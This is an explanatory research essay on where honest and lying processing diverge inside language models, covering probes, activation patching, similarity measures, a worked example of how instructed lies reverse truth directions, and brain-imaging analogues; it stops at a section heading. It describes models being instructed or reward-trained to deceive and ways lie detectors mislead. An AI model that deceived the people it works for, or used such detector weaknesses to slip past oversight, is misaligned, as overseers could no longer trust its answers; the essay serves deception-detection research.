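# Where honest and deceptive processing separate inside language models

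## What is compared when a model answers honestly and when it lies

A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. A chatbot built on one will say that Tokyo is in Japan when asked plainly, but can say that it is not when told to lie. Anyone who has the program's files can record every number it computes while producing either reply. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question twice and compare the numbers from an honest run, which ends in the answer the model gives when asked plainly, with those from a lying run, which ends in an answer it otherwise treats as false.

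Developers want a detector that can identify when a model is lying, even if its words alone don't reveal the lie. To build one, they need to know where in the network, and at which word, lying changes the model's processing. This is hard to determine because the honest and deceptive runs differ in several ways at once, some of them unrelated to lying.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the stack in terms of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it the outputs of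 the layer's attention heads and feed-forward block.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head at one position assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the running vector at its own position. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In Llama-2-70b-chat, the subject of an early experiment on lying, the running vector holds 8,192 numbers, and each layer has 64 attention heads that each output 128 numbers. Researchers call all these intermediate numbers activations.

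Information flows only forwards through the text, so most experimenters take their measurements at the last token before the answer. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, this is the only position with access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from it.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that takes an activation and returns the probability that some property holds, such as the statement in the prompt being true. Researchers fit it on labelled examples and test it on new ones. If it succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property, though the model may not use that information.

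In activation patching, researchers record a model's activations in one run and copy some of them over the corresponding activations in another. If copying activations from an honest run into a lying run makes the model answer honestly, those activations were enough to change the answer.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Each layer adds to what it receives, so the change carries through to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. A common way to find the direction is to take the average activations on examples that show a trait and subtract the average on examples that do not.

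### False answers and dishonest ones

A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it gives a false answer without lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models lie under pressure, separates inaccuracy from lying by comparing the facts, the model's belief and its statement. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the facts, and it lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. By this definition, a lie can be true by accident, as it would be if a model that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia were ordered to lie and named Canberra.

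Intention is hard to establish in a program, and some researchers leave it out. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This still requires knowing what the model believes. Where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true, honesty is "operationally undefined", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). In practice, saying that a model believes or knows something means that it consistently gives that answer when nothing pushes it towards another.

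Experimenters check in several ways that a model knows whether a statement is true. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, started with true and false statements on six subjects, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They kept a statement only if a 7-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.85. The larger model they studied, which has 70 billion parameters and belongs to the same family, presumably knows what the smaller one knows. This filter is sensible but indirect. Under one wording of the honest prompt, the larger model still judged only about 65% of the chemical-element statements correctly, compared with 89% under another.

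Their stronger evidence is the pattern of errors under the lying instruction. A model that couldn't tell true statements from false ones would be right about half the time on true-or-false questions. To be right only 3% of the time, it must have told them apart and then given the opposite answer. The low score has to hold for true and false statements separately, since a model that answers "False" to everything is also wrong about every true statement. Llama leaned toward "False" at first, because its incorrect "True" answers tended to begin with filler words and its "False" answers did not. Campbell and his co-authors avoided this by writing the start of the reply themselves, so that the next token had to be "True" or "False".

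Other groups question the model under test itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sample five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt and discard the question if the answer disagrees with the facts. Ren and colleagues ask three neutral questions, add two indirect ones for yes-or-no matters, and record "no belief" when the replies conflict.

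All these checks establish what a model believes in one context and rely on it believing the same thing in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that it always does. When they told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. It was easier to convince when the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. This is less of a concern for the Tokyo and Japan example, because an instruction to lie about geography gives the model no reason to think the geography has changed.

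Their other objection, which applies directly to the experiments with Llama, is that a model that states a falsehood on command may be playing a part or carrying out an instruction, without misleading anyone. One of the lying prompts that Campbell and colleagues tried doesn't mention lying; it instructs the model to output "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true. Studying instructed lies, which the prompt orders, is therefore different from studying spontaneous lies, which a model tells under some incentive without being told to. Instructed lies are far easier to produce and label in bulk, and most of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from them.

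### One statement under two instructions

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple version of the design. The model has to answer "True" or "False" to a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." In the honest condition, the prompt begins "You are an honest AI assistant and must always be truthful" and asks for a correct assessment. In the lying condition, the prompt calls the assistant "dishonest", says it "must always be deceptive" and asks for an incorrect assessment. A neutral prompt includes neither description. The researchers record the residual stream at every layer, at the last token before the answer.

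Adding a false statement, for instance that Tokyo is in Peru, completes a two-by-two design. A model that always obeys produces these four cases:

| Statement | Instruction | Truth of the statement | Answer | Answer against knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | honest | true | "True" | no |
| Tokyo is in Japan | lying | true | "False" | yes |
| Tokyo is in Peru | honest | false | "False" | no |
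| Tokyo is in Peru | lying | false | "True" | yes |

If +1 stands for a true statement, the answer "True" and the honest instruction, and −1 stands for their opposites, then a perfectly obedient model's answer equals the truth multiplied by the instruction. Multiplying the truth by the answer shows whether the two agree. This product always equals the instruction, so the last column of the table is identical to the second. For such a model, this design therefore cannot distinguish a conflict between knowledge and output from the mere presence of an instruction to lie.

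Suppose an experimenter runs the Japan statement under both instructions and finds that the model's activity starts to differ at layer 15. The meaning of this result depends on which of the columns the measurement reflects.

A difference between the honest and lying runs may reflect the wording of the prompts. The prompts contain different words, so the runs differ at those words before the first layer. The last token is the same in both, and the runs differ there as soon as an attention head brings in information from the instruction, perhaps in the first layer. At that point, the difference shows only that this information has reached the last token. Two honest prompts with different wording would produce the same kind of difference, and the neutral prompt is useful because it shows how large that difference is without an instruction to lie.

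The model's representation of whether the statement is true is expected to be the same in the honest and lying runs, because Tokyo is in Japan in both. A split at layer 15 would mean that the model had changed this representation from "true" to "false" before it answered. To test for this, the experimenter also needs false statements to find the truth direction (the vector from the average activity for false statements to the average for true ones). The experimenter then checks whether the Japan statement falls on the true or the false side along this direction in the lying run.

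If the measurement tracks the model's upcoming answer, layer 15 is where the choice between "True" and "False" first appears. The same split would then appear without any lying, between two honest runs with different answers, such as one about Japan and one about Peru.

A signal of conflict, by contrast, would group the lie about Japan with the lie about Peru and separate both from the honest runs. If the model computes this signal by comparing the fact it has retrieved with the answer it is about to output, the signal can't appear until both are available, so a late layer would be the natural place to look. But a trace of the instruction would group the four cases in the same way.

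Campbell and colleagues found a reversal in the middle layers of Llama but left open what reverses. They wrote that it could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, or something to do with answer tokens.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate some of these. The prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival. The model answers in a code that changes on every trial. If the bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the model should answer K to the ally and L to the rival. The experimenter can therefore label the true bit, the prescribed answer and the letter separately, and can also record the model's reply. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be detecting either one, and adding more ally trials would not resolve the ambiguity.

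A probe's score can depend drastically on which trials it was fitted on. Jayabahu used reward to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival every time, and scored probes by AUROC, here the chance that a probe ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0 (0.5 is guessing). At the final layer, on trials with rivals, a probe fitted on honest trials scored 0.006, ranking the trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone with only the first figure might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many examples to learn from, and since the prompt states the bit outright, it may be reading a retained copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

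von Klinski and colleagues raise the matching problem for lie detectors. In several of the datasets that earlier groups used to train probes, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the head of a conversation) is enough by itself to predict whether the answer is a lie. Their remedy is to place the truthful answer and the false one under the same prompt, so that the instruction no longer gives the label away. They add that true answers are usually also the more probable ones and the ones that comply with what the model has learned to do. To separate truth from compliance they ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then present the correct sum in round brackets and a wrong one in square. A probe that prefers the wrong sum has been tracking obedience.

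### Three levels of explanation

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) proposed studying deception in AI with a framework that neuroscientists use to work out what a difference in activity explains. The framework, from the neuroscientist David Marr, distinguishes three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. For a supermarket cash register, the computational level is the function it performs, which is addition. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and the steps it takes to add them, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying when a column sums to ten or more. The implementation level is the machinery, which might be gears or silicon.

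At the computational level, an account of lying defines what counts as a lie and identifies which inputs cause one. At the algorithmic level, it describes how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an output. At the implementation level, it identifies the particular layers, heads and circuits involved. He and colleagues judged that most interpretability research had focused on implementation, while the computational level, which they thought perhaps primary, remained relatively unexplored. The disputes over belief and role-play support this view, because researchers cannot interpret what happens in a model's layers during a run without first deciding whether the run counts as lying.

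At the algorithmic level, they call on researchers to examine the representational spaces across a model's layers and test which of these spaces systematically separate deception from honesty. Researchers would then trace how particular inputs move the model's activity away from the path it takes when the model is honest. The same analysis could show whether every kind of deception uses the same algorithm.

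The geometry of activity, meaning how the patterns for different inputs are arranged relative to one another, cannot by itself support a causal claim. A layer may separate honest from lying runs perfectly because it holds a trace of the instruction that nothing downstream uses. Probes have the same weakness, since they can pick up anything that correlates with the property of interest. Such measures can help form and test hypotheses, but causal claims need interventions. Even then, a successful swap of activity between runs shows only that changing this part is sufficient to change the answer, not that it is necessary, because another route may produce the same behaviour.

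## How neuroscientists compare patterns of activity, and how this applies to layers

Neuroscientists who record a few hundred neurons while an animal does different tasks have much the same problem as someone comparing a language model's honest and lying runs, because the conditions differ in several ways at once. Some of their measures compare only the distances between patterns of activity and ignore which neuron contributed what. Others train a probe in one condition and test it in another, which keeps track of individual neurons. Both kinds work on a language model's layers, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same lie. If every pattern has its sign reversed in the lying run, the distances between patterns stay the same, but a probe trained on the honest run can give the wrong answers.

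### Tables of distances

Two brains have no neurons in common, and a computer model has none at all, so nobody can line up their activity unit by unit. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables of distances instead. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the experimenter presents the same n stimuli to both systems and, within each system, computes a distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli. The usual choices are one minus the correlation between the two patterns, or the ordinary straight-line distance. The result is a square table D with zeros on the diagonal and n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries. The RSA score is the correlation between the entries of the two tables:

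RSA = corr( D₁(i, j), D₂(i, j) ), taken over all pairs i < j

Only the stimuli have to match. One system can have 300 units and the other 4,096.

One of the two tables can also come from a hypothesis. To test whether a brain region separates animals from objects, an experimenter writes 0 for each pair of the same kind and 1 for each mixed pair, then correlates this table with the measured distances. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) applies the method to the word vectors of language models as they train. The three obvious tables for the statements about Tokyo are for truth, answer and instruction. Each has a 1 wherever the two statements in a pair differ in that property.

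Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating ranks, since a hypothesis usually predicts which pairs lie further apart but not by how much. Tables of zeros and ones leave many pairs tied, so the choice of rank correlation matters. In their simulation, Spearman's coefficient ranked two simple category tables significantly above the table that had generated the data, while Kendall's τ_A ranked the correct table first. Kendall's τ_A is the number of comparisons on which two tables agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of comparisons.

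Neuroscientists also compare each score with a noise ceiling, the score that a correct hypothesis would reach given the noise in the data. For the upper bound, they average the tables of all subjects and correlate the average with each subject's own table. This slightly overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that subject's table, so for the lower bound they leave it out. The ceiling can be low. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) reported an average RSA score of about 0.55 between the brains of different people reading the same chapter of *Harry Potter*. A language model returns the same activations every time it reads the same text, so to estimate a ceiling for a model, the experimenter has to introduce variation, for example by rewording the prompts.

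Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019, uses similarities in place of distances. Let X be the activations of one layer, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Let Y be the same for another layer or another run. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number results from computing the dot product of every pair of rows within X and within Y, writing out each table of dot products as one long vector, and taking the cosine between the two vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, and equals 1 when the tables match up to an overall scale. CKA differs from RSA in using the sizes of the entries rather than their ranks, and in including the diagonal, which holds each stimulus's similarity to itself. Both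 choices cause trouble in practice.

### Testing a probe in a new condition

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys as they did a task. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to only two of the four images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials the correct response to every image switched without warning, so the monkey had to remember which of two sets of rules, or contexts, was in force. The task resembles instructed lying in that the context reversed the monkey's responses, much as an instruction to lie reverses a model's answers.

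Experimenters ordinarily train a probe on some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions. Bernardi and colleagues instead trained a probe on some conditions and tested it on the rest. For example, they might train it to tell the two contexts apart on rewarded trials, then test it on unrewarded ones. They call the probe's accuracy, averaged over all the ways of choosing the training conditions, cross-condition generalisation performance. Language model researchers call the same procedure probe transfer.

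In the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary probe decoded the context with about 90% accuracy just after the image appeared, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, an ordinary probe was equally accurate just before neurons there responded to the image, and cross-condition generalisation was about 80%.

An ordinary decoder can succeed without generalising because there are many neurons and few conditions. If eight points are scattered at random in a space of several hundred dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any four of them from the other four. Bernardi and colleagues showed this by training a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was large or small. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and ordinary probes on the last hidden layer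 could tell the groups apart almost perfectly for all 35. Only the probes for the two splits that the network had learned to report generalised to digits outside their training set. A probe that separates honest from lying runs with 99% accuracy in a layer of 4,096 activations is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents honesty in a general form.

They also linked generalisation to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two prefrontal areas, all statistically significant. Ordinary decoding fell by an estimated 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas. These drops were not much smaller, but they were about three times as uncertain and not statistically significant. The difference between the two measures is therefore less clear than it appears from the significance tests alone.

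A companion measure, the parallelism score, needs no probe. Take the average activity in one condition where a variable is positive, subtract the average in a matching condition where it is negative, and scale the result to length 1. Do the same for the other pairs of conditions. The score is the average cosine between these arrows:

PS = maximum over pairings of the average of cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

Parallel arrows give 1, and randomly placed conditions give a value near 0. Bernardi and colleagues take the maximum to avoid assuming in advance which conditions belong together. They warn that a probe may fail to generalise even when parallelism is high, because the scatter of individual trials can tilt its boundary and the test conditions may lie much closer together than the training ones.

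Accuracy in a new condition can also fall below chance. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, researchers trained a probe to tell left from right for a person's own position on a screen, then tested it on the positions of two prey. Its accuracy was 0.73 for the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for the other, both far from the accuracy with shuffled labels. They interpret the 0.32 as an inverted axis. The signal still separated left from right, but with the sign reversed, so swapping the probe's two labels would raise its accuracy to 0.68.

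### From moments to layers

King and Dehaene described a further variant in 2014. They train a probe on brain activity at one moment and test it at every other moment. Repeating this for every moment gives a square table of training times against testing times. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* compares how long each probe keeps working with how long new probes, trained at each moment, can read the same property. If the new probes succeed for much longer than any single probe does, the information persists but the pattern that carries it changes. If probes trained at two different moments each work at their own moment but fail at the other, *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* infers that significantly different populations of neurons are active at those moments.

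*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* applies the method to a problem that also arises in experiments on lying. People saw a cue for a task and then an object, and the researchers could decode the task from brain activity throughout the trial. The signal might have come from a memory of what the cue looked like, the choice the person was about to make, or an abstract representation of the rule. In a language model, the corresponding sources are the prompt's wording, the upcoming answer and an intention to lie, and successful decoding at a single layer could reflect any of them.

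For a language model, layers take the place of moments. A probe trained on one layer can run on another without conversion because every layer adds to the same residual stream. The 700th number at layer 10 and the 700th at layer 20, for example, belong to one running total. If several layers encode the distinction in the same way, the table of training layers against testing layers shows a square block of high scores. If the encoding changes at every layer, only the diagonal is high. The running total tends to grow as layers add to it, which can push activations past a probe's threshold even when its direction still works, so measuring how well the probe ranks examples is safer than counting correct labels.

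### Three directions and a reversal

A small calculation shows what these measures can recover from the design with two statements and two instructions. Suppose the average activity at some layer is the sum of three perpendicular steps, of length a along the truth direction, b along the answer direction and c along an instruction direction. The steps go forwards for a true statement, the answer "True" and the honest instruction, respectively, and backwards for their opposites.

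| Case | Truth | Answer | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, honest | +a | +b | +c |
| Japan, lying | +a | −b | −c |
| Peru, honest | −a | −b | +c |
| Peru, lying | −a | +b | −c |

An obedient model's answer is the product of the truth and instruction columns, so any two rows differ in exactly two signs. Changing the sign in the truth column moves the activity by 2a, which adds 4a² to the squared distance. Two cases with the same instruction differ in truth and answer, so the squared distance between them is 4(a² + b²). The table below uses a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3 for an earlier layer, and a = 1, b = 3 and c = 3 for a later one.

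| Pair of cases | Squared distance | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instruction, different truth | 4(a² + b²) | 20 | 40 |
| Same truth, different instruction | 4(b² + c²) | 40 | 72 |
| Same answer, different truth | 4(a² + c²) | 52 | 40 |

The values of a, b and c can be recovered from the distances alone. The first distance plus the third, minus the second, equals 8a². For the earlier layer that is 20 + 52 − 40 = 32, so a = 2. Similarly, b² = (20 + 40 − 52)/8 = 1 and c² = (40 + 52 − 20)/8 = 9, so b = 1 and c = 3. For the later layer, the same method gives a = 1, b = 3 and c = 3.

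Correlating the distances with one hypothesis table at a time would miss this. In the earlier layer, the ordinary correlation is 0.93 for the instruction table, −0.14 for the truth table and −0.79 for the answer table. The layer codes truth with a strength of 2, but the correlation for truth is slightly negative because the instruction separates the cases more than truth does. A multiple regression of the squared distances on all three tables recovers 4a², 4b² and 4c² exactly. With only four cases, the regression can't include a constant term, because the three tables add up to 2 for every pair. With several statements per case, the constant can be estimated from the distances between statements of the same case.

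Now take the direction from false to true within each condition, as an experimenter with a probe would. In the honest runs, subtracting the Peru case from the Japan case leaves 2a along the truth direction and 2b along the answer direction. In the lying runs it leaves 2a and −2b. The instruction cancels both times. The dot product of the two differences is 4a² − 4b², and each has squared length 4a² + 4b², so

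cosine = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

The cosine similarity is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 in the earlier layer and (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 in the later one. The honest and lying truth directions start out roughly aligned and end up nearly opposite.

The cosine becomes negative once b is larger than a, even though nothing in the calculation turned "true" into "false" inside the model. This will happen in any obedient model whose late layers code the upcoming answer more strongly than the truth. The truth signal doesn't have to weaken. If a had stayed at 2 while b rose to 6, the cosine would still be −0.8. The truth and answer directions don't have to be at right angles either. If they overlap, the cross terms cancel in the dot product, and its sign still depends only on whether a or b is larger. This could explain the reversal that Campbell and colleagues found in Llama, and the late antiparallel directions that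 *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) lists among earlier findings on instructed deception.

A probe fitted on honest runs will point along the combined direction, with weight a on truth and b on the answer, because the two always agree in those runs. Suppose that individual statements scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the earlier layer, the probe correctly classifies 99% of honest runs and 91% of lying runs. In the later layer, it correctly classifies 99.9% of honest runs but only 0.6% of lying runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of run puts no weight on the answer, which no longer predicts the truth, and correctly classifies 84% of both honest and lying runs in the later layer. Jayabahu's two probes show the same pattern on the rival trials, where one was almost always wrong and the other was always right.

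RSA and CKA can miss the reversal if an experimenter makes one distance table from the honest runs and another from the lying runs of the same statements, then compares the two. In both tables, a true statement and a false one are 4(a² + b²) apart, and two true statements are at the same point. The tables are identical because flipping a pattern over leaves the distances within it unchanged. Both scores therefore equal 1, even in the later layer, where the cosine is −0.8. The reversal appears only when honest and lying runs go into the same table, which then includes distances between the two kinds of run.

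The parallelism score can also hide a reversal because it takes the maximum over pairings. For truth, Japan can be paired with Peru either under the same instruction or where the answer is the same. The second pairing gives (a² − c²)/(a² + c²). If the later layer represented the instruction only weakly, with c = 0.5, the first pairing would score −0.8 and the second 0.6, so the published definition would return 0.6. Experimenters looking for a reversal should fix the pairing within each instruction.

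Testing a probe across layers has a similar limitation. In honest runs, with truth as the first coordinate, the earlier layer's probe points along (2, 1), and the later layer separates true from false along (1, 3). The cosine between these directions is 0.71, so the probe transfers well and the two layers seem to share a code for truth. But truth's share of the squared separation falls from 80% in the earlier layer to 10% in the later one. This change shows up only when the earlier honest probe is tested on the later layer's lying runs, where the cosine is −0.14.

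The calculation also shows why the network needs an answer direction. If b were 0, the four cases would sit at the corners of a flat rectangle, with truth along one side and the instruction along the other. The two cases with the answer "True" would occupy opposite corners, so no straight boundary could separate them from the two "False" cases. This combination is called an exclusive or (XOR), because the answer is "False" when either the statement is false or the instruction is to lie, but not both. The network therefore has to separate the cases along a third dimension, the answer direction, before the final layer can select the word. If the three strengths become equal, every pair of cases is the same distance apart. An ordinary probe can then read all three properties, but none of them generalises to a new condition.

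In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a probe trained to read an XOR from monkeys' brain activity for one set of stimuli already worked on another set at the first stage of learning. The correlation between the two sets' coding of shape, a simpler property, was 0.15 at that stage, which was not significant, and rose to 0.48 by the last stage. The corresponding check in a language model is to fit a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about chemical elements.

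In this design, no geometric measure can distinguish a model that has prepared the word "False" from one that now represents the statement as false, because a representation of the answer and a representation of truth that the model has inverted for lying have the same labels in every case. Separating them requires a different response format, such as Jayabahu's changing code letters.

### How the scores mislead

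The most common problem with representational similarity analysis (RSA) is that the stimuli differ in some way nobody has labelled. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares people's choices of the odd word out with the geometry of language models' representations. The two align, but the alignment depends on concreteness, roughly whether a word names something one can touch. The researchers had already accounted for the obvious confounds of word length, frequency and spelling when they chose the words. In experiments on lying, true statements may contain more familiar pairs of words than false ones. "Tokyo" occurs near "Japan" far more often than near "Peru", so an RSA comparison based on truth labels would pick up this familiarity as readily as truth.

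Experimenters can make a table for each possible explanation for a similarity and fit all the tables together in one regression. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares brain activity with small language models during the learning of an artificial language. Its regression includes tables for the length of the stimulus, the block of the experiment, and an untrained copy of the model, which accounts for similarity that comes from the architecture and the inputs alone.

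High similarity between honest and lying runs means little without a baseline. Two sentences about Tokyo share words, so their activations will be similar in almost any network, whether it is told to be honest or to lie. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's geometry is shared with other models. They averaged the word similarities inside seven language models and correlated the result with those inside an eighth, repeating this with each of the eight models held out in turn. The mean correlation was 0.74. Similarities based on the held-out model's own choices of related words had a correlation of only 0.43 with its internal similarities.

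Schiekiera and colleagues also subtract the average vector before comparing activations, because a transformer's activations tend to point in roughly the same direction. In the worked example, suppose we add the same component of length 20, at right angles to the rest, to all four cases in the earlier layer. The cosines between cases then fall between 0.94 and 0.98, so every pair seems nearly identical. After we subtract the average, they range from 0.29 to −0.86. Subtraction won't help if one unit has a huge value that varies from stimulus to stimulus. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation, as Bernardi and colleagues do for neurons, keeps such a unit from dominating the comparison.

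CKA is especially sensitive to extreme values because it squares the activations and then squares the products. For example, if one layer gives each of 100 statements +1 or −1 according to its truth, and another layer does so according to an unrelated property, the CKA between the layers is 0. Moving one statement 10 units away from the rest in both layers raises CKA to 0.50, and moving it 20 units raises it to 0.94, even though the layers are still unrelated on the other 99 statements. Recomputing the score without the most distant points is a useful check.

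Small samples inflate CKA as well. If two layers of d units contain independent random numbers for n stimuli, their expected score is roughly d/(d + n). This happens because each stimulus is much more similar to itself than to any other, which makes the diagonals of both similarity tables large. With 4,096 units and 100 stimuli, two layers with nothing in common would score about 0.98. Corrected versions of CKA leave out the diagonal. RSA never includes it, so it avoids this particular bias.

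Estimated distances are also biased. Nili and colleagues point out that noise can only push an estimated distance up from zero, so two conditions with the same true average will seem to differ. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 units, each of which varies between statements with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the experimenter averages 50 separately drawn statements for each condition. The expected squared distance between two identical conditions is then 2 × 4,096 × 0.25/50, or about 41. The real distances in the earlier layer of the worked example were 20, 40 and 52. If a layer represented nothing at all, an experimenter working backwards from its estimated distances would conclude that it coded truth, answer and instruction with strengths of about 2.3 each.

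The same noise pulls cosines towards zero. A true cosine of 0.6 between the honest and lying truth directions would be measured as about 0.2, and one of −0.8 as −0.4. The sign stays the same, but the size depends on how many statements the experimenter used, so it is risky to compare cosines from different papers or to read a value near zero as evidence that two directions are independent.

Cross-validated distances remove the bias. The experimenter splits the statements into two halves, computes the difference between conditions in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences instead of a squared length. Because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, the errors cancel on average, and conditions that don't differ give values scattered around zero, some of them negative. Nili and colleagues use a refined version that also gives less weight to noisy combinations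 of units and converts the result to a t value, which the experimenter can use to test whether each pair of conditions really differs.

A similarity score can also be too low. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks that solved a task in new ways, and considered penalising similarity to an existing network. They rejected RSA and CKA because a network could keep the old solution in some of its dimensions and fill the rest with irrelevant activity, which can push both scores arbitrarily close to zero. If the similarity table of the irrelevant activity is three times as large as that of the shared part and unrelated to it, CKA falls to 0.32. A lying run could likewise contain an intact copy of everything in the honest run, plus a great deal of activity about the deceptive persona in its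 prompt. Qian and Pehlevan instead measured how well a linear map could predict the old network's activity from the new one's. Applied to lying, that means predicting the honest run's activations from the lying run's, which works as long as the honest content is still there.

### RSA inside language models

Abnar and colleagues used nearly the required design in 2019. They ran the same model on the same words, varying only the number of preceding sentences, and compared the geometries with RSA. In BERT, an early transformer, each added sentence changed the representations, more in the first layer than in the last. In two older kinds of network, the first layer's representations stopped changing after about three sentences. Replacing the preceding sentences with an instruction to lie would make this a comparison of honest and lying runs, but if each kind of run had a separate table, the comparison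 would miss a reversal.

Schiekiera and colleagues give the fullest recent layer-by-layer example. For each of 5,000 nouns, they had eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, pick the two most related words from lists of 16. They then compared the similarities implied by those choices with the similarities between the models' activations at every layer. When the noun appeared in a short prompt about its meaning or about the task, the two sets of similarities matched best about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match was at about 72%. In a 32-layer model, those depths correspond to about layers 10 and 23, even though the words, the behaviour and the measure were the same. The layer at which lying appears to begin could shift as far if the experimenter changed the prompt or the token.

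RSA can also track activity through a text token by token. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step in worked solutions to problems and compared the clean and corrupted versions in a sliding window of three tokens, halfway up the network. They computed a distance table for each version at each position and correlated the two. In Gemma 2 9B, the scores had little relation to performance. On a bracket-matching task, the RSA score was 0.42 and a probe could read the depth of the brackets with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right. On logic puzzles, the score was 0.25 and the model was right 99% of the time. Corrupting the reasoning in those puzzles increased its confidence in the correct answer. The two tasks use very different texts, so comparing how stable their geometries are would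 require a separate ceiling for each score. The bracket task still shows that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read.

No published study appears to have applied full RSA to honesty, with honest and lying runs in one table and separate hypothesis tables for truth, answer and instruction. Long and colleagues come closest, comparing truthful, neutral and deceptive conditions layer by layer. They measure the cosine between activations and the overlap between active features, which they extract with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Each comparison is between two whole conditions, so it cannot separate the effects of truth, answer and instruction.

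*Think Before You Lie* (2026) measures similarity among honest responses and among deceptive ones. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model, pairs of honest reasoning texts have an average similarity of 0.96, and pairs of deceptive ones 0.87. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures are 0.95 and 0.94. These averages show how tightly each group clusters, but they don't include the distances between honest and deceptive responses, which RSA would need.

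The missing experiment would not need much compute. A hundred statements under one lying prompt and two differently worded honest prompts make 300 patterns and 44,850 distances per layer, and running the model once on each combination gives the patterns for every layer. The second honest prompt would show how much wording alone changes the patterns. Control tables could account for shared words and familiarity, and cross-validation would keep noise from looking like a signal. Plotting the fitted strengths of truth, answer and instruction against depth would then show whether a reversal comes from a growing answer signal, a shrinking truth signal, or both.

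## Brain scans of people who lie and people who are merely selfish

People who lie for money are usually also being selfish, so the brain activity that accompanies their lies may reflect the selfishness alone. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested this by scanning the same people in two games with the same payoffs, only one of which let them lie. A predictor trained to detect the lies did almost as well at detecting selfish choices that involved no lie. Experiments on language models face a similar problem, because an instruction or incentive to lie changes much besides the truth of the answer.

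### Earlier attempts to find lies in the brain

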